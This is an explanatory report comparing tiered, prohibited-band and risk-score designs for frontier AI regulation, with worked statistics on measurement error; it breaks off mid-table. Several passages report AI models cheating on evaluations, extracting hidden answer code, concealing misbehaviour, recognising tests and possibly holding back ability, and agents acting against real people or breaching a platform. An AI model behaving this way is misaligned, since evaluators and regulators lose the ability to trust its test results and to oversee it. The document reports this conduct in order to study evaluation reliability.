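# Regulating frontier AI by a few tiers and bans or by a risk score for each model

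## What tiers, prohibited bands and risk scores are

Frontier AI regulation is the enacted and proposed law that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it treats some models more strictly than others, and there are three basic tools for doing so. A tier is a class of models that all carry the same legal duties. A prohibited band is a range of training size, tested ability or estimated risk in which the law forbids training or deployment. A risk score is an estimate of one model's risk, on a fine scale, that determines that model's duties.

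Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and testers estimate a 3 in 1,000 chance that it contributes to a disaster in its first year. Three invented laws would treat this model differently. Under a tier law, the developer of any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train must publish a safety plan, report accidents and admit an outside auditor once a year. The company would have the same duties as a rival whose model took three times as many operations. Under a law with a prohibited band that starts at an estimated risk of 2 in 1,000, the company could not release the model. Under a score law that requires 100 hours of outside testing for each 1 in 1,000 of estimated risk, the model would need 300 hours of testing.

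Now suppose the testers were wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The duties under the tier law don't change, but the ban has kept a permissible model off the market, and the score law has required 200 hours too many from the company. The tier law avoided the error only because it counted operations, while the other two laws relied on the risk estimate. A tier law with its line at an estimated risk of 2 in 1,000 would have put the model in the wrong tier. A fair comparison has to separate what the regulator measures, how finely it divides the measure, and the consequences for the developer.

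### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Sexton's memo for the think tank Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), listed seven such models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects rival definitions based on relative capability, on capability plus risk, or on training compute, and notes that some critics call the term hype. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential proposal, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they wanted come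 before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

The disagreement matters because, under a purely relative definition, a model that can help someone build a weapon drops out of the regulated class when a rival overtakes it, even though it is no safer than before. Legal texts add their own labels, such as "dual-use foundation models" in the US executive order of 2023 and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that these phrases are not synonyms.

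Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, often means operations per second, which is a speed.) A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies. The AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the California and New York laws have theirs at 10^26, ten times as much. A computing cluster that performed a billion billion operations every second would take about 116 days to reach the lower threshold and a little over three years to reach the higher one.

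A capability threshold is an ability that triggers a duty or ban when tests show that a model has it. Typical candidates are enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control, both of which Anderljung and colleagues already listed in 2023. Several AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies.

Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer can deploy a model to the public through a chatbot, to other companies through an interface that their software calls, or internally for its own staff. It can also release the model with open weights, which means publishing the learned numbers that make up the model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Open release helps outside researchers, but the developer can no longer watch how people use the model or switch it off, so any duty to monitor use has to fall on someone else.

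### What to measure, how finely to divide it, and what follows

The usual list of things to measure goes back to *Drawing Lines* (November 2023), which Rishi Bommasani wrote for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models while EU negotiators were still arguing over foundation models in the AI Act. He considered tiers based on properties of the developer, such as its headcount; the resources that went into the model, chiefly compute; evaluations, meaning tests of the model itself; and demonstrated impact, such as the number of applications that run on the model. He rejected developer properties because young startups were building some of the most influential models. He warned against using compute alone because nobody had shown that it predicts the results of risk tests, let alone a model's effect on society. He thought evaluations were promising but immature.

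That left impact, which Bommasani favoured on principle because the reason to scrutinise a model is what it does to people. The EU also had a precedent in its Digital Services Act, which puts the strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But people mostly reach foundation models through other companies' products, and nobody was counting those users. He proposed making providers of high-risk AI applications declare which foundation model they depend on. He conceded that a model has an impact only after it has been on the market for a while, which is a problem for a regulator who fears a first catastrophe.

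*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the governor's request, kept the four-way list but dropped the idea of one best measure. By default, it matches the measure to the purpose, using headcount or revenue if the aim is to spare startups and test results if the aim is to prevent misuse. It also adds practical checks, including how early anyone can know a measure's value and whether outsiders can verify it.

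| Measure | Example for AI | When the number first becomes available | Precedent in another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff or revenue | Before training | US workplace rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | US clean-air permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year |
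| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After development | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After deployment | 45 million monthly users under the Digital Services Act |

A regulator cannot ban a training run based on a test that only the finished model can take. A ban on training therefore has to be based on compute, the developer's identity, or a forecast, whereas a ban on deployment can be based on test results. Compute may be harder to verify, however, because outsiders can rerun a test but may need to monitor the developer's computing facilities to confirm a compute figure. A risk estimate has all of these difficulties, because it has to combine what the model can do with how well its safeguards work and who will have access to it.

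How finely to divide the measure is a separate decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds cut them into discrete classes. Stanford CRFM offered the US income tax as an example of thresholds that create a series of tiers. But a developer who crosses into a higher tier takes on the whole list of duties at once, whereas a taxpayer who enters a higher bracket pays the higher rate only on the income above the line, so the tax bill rises smoothly.

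Tiers can be very coarse even when they are based on precise measures. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, originally sorted developers into three classes by training operations, revenue and spending. One of its sponsors, Rep. Lori Trahan, has since revised it. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the original version, under which anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it at release and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must do all of this and retain a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether their precautions are adequate. None of the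 three classes is a prohibited band.

Rules also differ in their consequences for the developer. Disclosure rules require it to publish or report information. The laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their approach as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An audit requires an outsider to check the developer. A licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority approves it, and a ban forbids it whatever the developer can show. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Otherwise, they differ mostly in their consequences for developers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft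 SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, with government evaluators working inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions a stricter measure, bans on superintelligence (AI that would exceed human ability), among the ideas with support in both parties.

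Because the three decisions are independent, a ban can rest on a risk estimate. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The original FRONTIER Act, which also had tiers, contained a similar power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 90 days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could renew the order only on a fresh finding. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier outlined a more graduated approach, in which a model's assessed risk would determine whether it could be released and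 with what safeguards, if any.

A government can also impose the consequence without the other two parts, or at least without publishing them. The advocacy group ARI claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Hashim and colleagues lend that some support by describing MONITOR's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. A developer in that position can face a ban without having a line to stay under or a score to improve.

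### What a rule can attach to

A rule also needs an object. It can attach to the model, the company, the use or the place, and many laws combine them.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, attached its duties to models above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that the model is often the wrong unit to regulate. Developers now combine several models with other software, and a hundred small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large one. Some risks, such as a foreign state stealing an algorithmic secret or an insider sabotaging a safety-critical system, do not come from a model's properties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that developers keep updating their models after release, with changes ranging from announced features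 to something closer to a bug fix, which makes it hard to say when an old model has become a new one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to the company instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They point to banking, where products change quickly and the riskiness of each depends on how the whole firm behaves. They contrast it with medicines, where development is slow and a finished drug rarely becomes riskier because of something the firm does later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against customary measures of company size because leading AI developers can have small staffs, small entities can build influential and risky models (its example is DeepSeek), and large firms in other industries would fall under rules that have little to do with them. A test of AI spending avoids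 much of this problem, but it would still miss a dangerous model that a developer built cheaply.

A licence can also apply to the company. Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would require every AI company to get a federal charter and Congress to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need a separate approval before release.

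Rules on use govern what people do with a model. Koonin (2026), at the Hoover Institution, considers regulating domestic applications broadly feasible and already underway, but sees regulating frontier development as a separate and much harder problem. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required businesses to write impact assessments when AI systems made decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording was broad enough to cover a small firm posting a job advertisement on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees it. Their more basic objection is that some frontier risks, such as a model that deceives its users, arise in training, and users can neither see nor fix them.

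A rule's geographic scope determines which developers it can cover. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) focuses on models trained within a country's territory and companies headquartered there. The AI Act covers models on the EU market, wherever their developers are.

Combining criteria can leave odd gaps. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents inside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*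 (2026), the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

### The question

Measurement error and developers' responses to the rules make it hard to choose among tiers, bands and scores. Measurement error is the gap between a model's estimated risk and its true risk. Developers can respond to a rule by model shifting, which means changing how they build, divide, describe or offer a model so that it falls under lighter rules. They can also move training, hosting, sales or the company's seat to another jurisdiction. The invented company described at the start could train its next model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations to stay out of the tier, tune it to do well on the tests behind the score, or release it abroad to escape the ban.

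The law can set duties too light, which lets through harm it could have prevented, or too heavy, which wastes effort and holds back useful models. The question is which design leads to a smaller total loss from both mistakes when regulators know risk poorly and developers can respond to the rules.

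## Finding out how precisely a model's risk can be measured

Regulators can measure some parts of a model's risk more precisely than others. Testers can count how often a model breaks into a simulated company network, but not how often it causes a catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count. To estimate expected harm, analysts first have to infer from a test score what the model can do. They then judge how much that ability would help someone who wants to cause damage, or help the model escape its developer's control, and how often either would happen. Finally, they estimate the amount of damage.

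Multiplying the quantities in this chain gives the expected harm. For misuse, a simple version is: expected harm per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that get past the safeguards × added chance of success because of the model × damage per success.

To use invented numbers, suppose analysts know each of these four factors to within a factor of 3 either way, with 95% confidence. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the analysts know the product to within a factor of 3² = 9 either way, so the top of the range is 81 times the bottom. (The logarithms of the factors add up, and the sum of four independent errors has √4 = 2 times the spread of one.) If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because one optimistic team made every judgement, the product could be off by a factor of 3⁴ = 81 in that direction.

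Now suppose the analysts know the damage per success only to within a factor of 100. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the product rises to a factor of about 146 either way. Knowing the other three factors perfectly would reduce that only to 100. Better testing of models therefore improves a risk estimate only slightly if the largest uncertainty is in a factor that testing doesn't measure.

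### From a test score to a capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sums up a model's ability as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

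| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Under the standard method, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom, but the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. Both of the other estimates fall outside the standard interval, which accounts for chance variation under one scoring rule but not for uncertainty about which rule to use. Neither the highest nor the lowest estimate is clearly right, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly, but a model that copied the answer hasn't shown that it can do days of work.

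METR could measure earlier models more precisely. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower. Estimates become less precise when a model's abilities approach the level of the hardest tasks in the set. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the same problem. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a set of short cyber exercises in which the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

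Test designers have responded with longer and less tidy tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly, from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks a model can complete. If he is right, the same score can understate a model's skill at tidy tasks, because the test lacks harder ones, and overstate its usefulness at work.

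### From a capability to misuse or loss of control

A model may be able to describe how to do something dangerous without being much help to a person who tries it. The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

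Frontier models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the chatbot group would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. The number who actually completed them was 4 of 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without (6.6%).

That comparison is nearly uninformative because there were only nine completions in all. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, after seeing the data, and estimated that chatbots made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The upper end is probably more useful to a regulator than the central estimate, since it makes a tenfold effect from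 these models in this setting very unlikely. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and newer models may help more. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

Cyber tests come closer to the real activity, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run, although the designers had planted no weaknesses. It is still uncertain how well this result predicts real attacks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the range had no security team, and a configuration error let the models reach internal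 services without first breaking in from outside. But the models might have done even better with better software around them, a larger budget or a human guide. A misuse estimate also depends on how much the models would help a human attacker, which AISI did not measure.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Leaving aside the accidental head start, the phrase fits the models' ability but not their risk, because safeguards and alert defenders could keep real damage well below what the models achieved in the test range.

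The risk of losing control of a model is also hard to measure, because it depends on what the model tends to do as well as on what it can do. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it concentrated on ability, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophe from current models. The model's misbehaviour included cheating and concealment, but it was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught it. METR took some comfort from this, since it thought OpenAI would probably catch worse misbehaviour too. METR said it could become *more* worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low count of incidents could therefore support either a low or a high estimate of risk. Finding out which estimate is right would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

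### From misuse or loss of control to expected harm

How often an AI catastrophe would occur, and how bad it would be, is a matter of judgement, and informed people disagree widely. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that collected estimates of extreme AI risks from experts and forecasters. The estimate at the 75th percentile was about 100 times the one at the 25th, and half of the respondents fell outside that range. The paper also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) for the finding that roughly half of top AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. That finding indicates the median view in a different group, but it doesn't show whether views have converged since 2023.

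Experts disagree so much that a regulator could change an estimate a hundredfold by replacing one expert with another, without learning anything new about the model. In the opening example, the invented model had an estimated risk of 3 in 1,000, and the ban started at 2 in 1,000. A hundredfold range around that estimate runs from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100, which includes risks both below and above the ban's threshold. Disagreement isn't the same as measurement error, since the experts could all be wrong in the same direction. The surveys also asked about AI in general, so a risk score requires another judgement about how much of the risk belongs to one model.

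Officials close to the evidence often avoid numbers. After the December cyber result, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned it was "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British business networks without human help, Help Net Security reports. He didn't say how many networks he meant. Current laws that rely on training compute don't depend on any step in this chain, but they have their own weaknesses.

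### Random error, bias and error of unknown size

*Random error* is the variation that would appear if testers repeated the same test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported 3 of 10. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so a difference of one run means very little.

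More data reduces random error, but halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many observations. The biology trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. By a standard sample-size formula, a 90% chance would have required about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

*Bias* shifts the result of every repeated test in the same direction. One source is weak effort by the testers. AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, on each short cyber task, but it keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time. Another source is the model's own behaviour during tests. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra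 showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use, or hold back some of its ability, and either would make it look safer than it is. Undetected cheating can have the opposite effect by inflating a model's ability score. All five models that AISI checked for cheating tried to get around its rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

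Precautions can cause bias too. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access that followed. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it, so the tighter controls make the test less realistic.

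Repeating a test doesn't remove its bias. A thousand runs under a low token limit would produce a very narrow interval around a number that is too low. Testers have to change the method by raising the token limit, bringing in a second team with different tools, reading the records for shortcuts, or comparing the scores with data from real use.

The most awkward case is when testers don't know how large their error is. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its December range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The planners of the biology trial had assumed that 40.4% of the chatbot group and 18.8% of the internet group would finish the core tasks, several times the rates they observed. The cyber forecast was too low and the biology forecast too high,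 so a regulator can't simply correct forecasts upwards. Testers can publish the result under each defensible assumption, as METR did with cheating, and record predictions before each test, so that past misses give at least a rough idea of how far to trust the next estimate.

### What testers can already measure well

The imprecision of risk measurements can be overstated. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the December range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty. The results therefore leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on that network under those conditions.

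Partial progress adds information when full successes are rare. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones as a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never did. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which shows much more about the gap between them. Counting steps also yielded some information from the biology trial, where the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of 22 stages. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people get further.

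Estimated trends have changed fairly little when analysts varied the data. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate set of software tasks. But the next two models exceeded the cyber trend by a wide margin, so the trend described past progress better than it predicted later results.

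Ranking models is easier than estimating the probability of harm, because an error that affects all the models equally cancels out when they are compared. For example, a low token limit may halve two models' scores without changing their order. AISI was therefore able to match the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with the best cyber models released four months earlier, using 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. Governments can also share this work. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment, compared Kimi K3 with other models on a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, and gave 95% intervals.

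Rankings are unreliable when scores are close. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on tasks it also called expert-level. Comparing models also doesn't cancel out errors that differ between them. For example, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Even a clear ranking depends on the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the December range, but AISI noted that it might with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

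A ranking also doesn't show how dangerous the top model is. Two years before AISI tested Mythos Preview, the top-ranked models could barely complete beginners' cyber tasks. A regulator therefore needs a fixed threshold as well, and a rough judgement of whether a model meets it may be enough. Despite its three conflicting estimates, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

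### What to ask of an estimate before attaching duties to it

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, lists the lack of reliable safety experiments among the main obstacles to such a scheme. It borrows a useful practice from aircraft certification, where the regulator sets the requirements and the manufacturer plans a test for each one before anyone has results. A regulator of AI models could likewise settle the method and scoring rules in advance, then ask whoever produced the risk estimate the following questions.

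1. Which steps from the score to the harm did somebody measure, and which did somebody assume? When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it looked for evidence about the model's effect on AI research and said that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. To attach a duty to that result, a regulator would have to supply the missing argument.

2. How many runs, tasks or people produced the number, and what does its interval leave out? The regulator should ask for the raw counts, since 3 out of 10 and 300 out of 1,000 are both 30%.

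3. Would another defensible method lead to a different duty? Suppose a law applied extra duties to any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would escape them if cheating counted as failure and fall under them on either of the other treatments. The estimate could not settle the matter, so the law would need its own rule on cheating.

4. How hard did the testers try? For Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. The regulator should also learn the computing budget, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the testers looked for signs of cheating or of the model recognising the test.

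5. Who controlled the evidence? OpenAI had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the review was about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic, whose internal work METR had studied for the estimate, redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A regulator should see such material even if the public can't.

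6. What did the estimators predict beforehand, and how accurate were their earlier predictions?

7. When does the estimate expire? A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the version that AISI had described in April, and solved a second range that had defeated it. Haigh advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The regulator should set a date for retesting and require a new estimate after any substantial change to the model.

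A numerical limit on risk needs good answers for every step in the chain. If the answers are weak, the regulator can instead base the duty on the last quantity in the chain that somebody measured well. For example, repeated break-ins on a hardened network can justify stronger security and reporting duties even if people disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

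## Choosing between a fine scale and a few tiers

A fine risk score can't leave a regulator worse off than a coarser measure, however noisy the score is, because the regulator can round it into the same tiers and impose the same duties. This weakens one argument for tiers, which is that testers measure risk badly. If they can't reliably tell a risk of 3 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 1,000, the argument goes, then duties set separately for those two models would differ because of noise, so the law should use a few broad tiers instead.

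Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved a general version of this point. Suppose there are two sources of information about the same unknown, and someone who saw only the first could imitate the second by blurring it, for example by rounding the result or adding random noise. Then anyone who draws correct conclusions and wants the best average outcome does at least as well with the first source, whatever decision they face. Conversely, if the first source is at least as good for every possible decision, the second must be a blurred copy of it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the theorem to sources with infinitely many possible results, which covers a continuous risk score.

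The theorem assumes that information is free, that the regulator interprets it correctly, and that developers behave the same way under either design. Anyone arguing for tiers has to show that at least one of these assumptions fails. Developers can game both tiers and scores, so their behaviour doesn't clearly favour either design. The remaining reasons to prefer tiers are the cost of detailed information and the regulator's mistakes in interpreting it. A worked example shows how large each has to be for tiers to be the better choice.

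### How much a fine scale gains

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the true risks of the regulated models follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so about two-thirds of models lie between −1 and 1. Testers' estimates equal the true risk plus a random error with variance s². The law sets each model a duty on the same scale, and the right duty equals the model's true risk. The loss is the square of the gap between the duty set and the right duty, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss, and a duty that is too heavy causes the same loss as one that is too light by the same amount.

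If the regulator ignores the estimates and gives every model the average duty, the average loss is 1.

The reliability of the estimates, R = 1/(1 + s²), is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between models. R falls from 0.8 at s = 0.5 to 0.2 at s = 2, where most of the variation is noise. The best guess of a model's true risk is its estimate multiplied by R. If s = 2 and a model's estimate is 2, its true risk is probably nearer 0.4. A regulator who bases duties on these corrected scores has an average loss of 1 − R.

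Suppose the regulator sorts the corrected scores into tiers and sets the lines and duties as well as possible. The corrected scores have a variance of R, and sorting them loses a fraction D of it. This adds RD to the fine scale's loss of 1 − R, for a total of 1 − R + RD. The fine scale's advantage over tiers is therefore RD. If the scores follow a bell curve, D is 0.363 with two tiers, 0.190 with three and 0.080 with five.

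| Error s | Reliability R | Loss with corrected score | Loss with three tiers | Advantage of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.352 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.595 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.038 |

The score does better than the tiers in every row, as Blackwell's theorem implies. But its advantage falls by three-quarters from the top row to the bottom one, because poor estimates give either design little information to use. Suppose that running a fine scale costs 0.10 more than running three tiers, in the same units as the loss. The score is then still better at s = 0.5, but the tiers are very slightly better at s = 1 and clearly better at s = 2. Imprecision alone never favours tiers, but as estimates get worse, a smaller extra running cost is enough to make tiers the better choice.

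The same arithmetic helps in choosing the number of tiers. Two tiers achieve 64% of what a corrected score could, three achieve 81% and five achieve 92%. If each additional tier cost 0.05 to run, the best number would be four at s = 0.5 and two at s = 2.

Poor estimates should also bring the tiers' duties closer together. At s = 0.5, the best duties for the top and bottom tiers are 1.09 above and below the middle one, while at s = 2 they are 0.55 above and below it. Bad estimates alone therefore don't justify a law with two tiers, one nearly free of duties and one very strict.

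It's hard to say which row describes frontier AI. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of extreme AI risk spanned a factor of 100. If the estimates followed a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, their standard deviation would be about 1.5 powers of ten. Suppose the true risks of frontier models had a standard deviation of one power of ten, which is a guess. Then s would be about 1.5, R would be about 0.31, and a corrected score would beat three tiers by about 0.06. If frontier models are more alike than that, the advantage would be smaller. This is a rough guide, since the survey asked about AI in general and the example doesn't cover errors that affect every model's estimate equally.

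### What happens when the regulator trusts the number too much

The invented score law that required 100 hours of testing for each 1 in 1,000 of estimated risk did not correct the estimate for measurement error. In the worked example, a regulator who uses the uncorrected estimate sets a duty that is wrong by exactly the measurement error, so the average loss is s². At s = 0.5 the loss is 0.25, only slightly worse than with the corrected score and still better than with three tiers. At s = 2 it is 4.0, four times the loss from a uniform duty. The uncorrected score becomes worse than the best three tiers once s passes about 0.66, and worse than a uniform duty once s passes 1.

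This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that the regulator combines each new estimate with earlier knowledge in proportion to how reliable the estimate is, a method statisticians call Bayesian updating. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that someone who always prefers more information, and can always find some decision for which the extra detail is useful, must be a Bayesian. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) likewise finds that the link between detail and value generally fails once updating isn't essentially Bayesian. As in the example, it lets people act on a distorted belief and calculates the result with the correct one. However, *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* cites earlier work on a broad variety of faulty updating rules under which having some information is never worse than having none.

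A regulator may have trouble making the correction, because it needs to know the size of the error and the average and spread of the true risks, and it has only a handful of frontier models from which to estimate them. The correction is also awkward to defend in court. A developer whose model tested as very safe would face heavier duties than it would based on its own results alone, because other companies' models tested as riskier.

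Tiers can be wrong in the same way, since whoever draws them may also assume the estimates are better than they are. The next table compares designs when s is really 2. The last design combines a score with a minimum and maximum duty, equal to the duties of the bottom and top tiers in the row above it.

| Design | What the designer assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | s = 2 (correct) | 0.80 |
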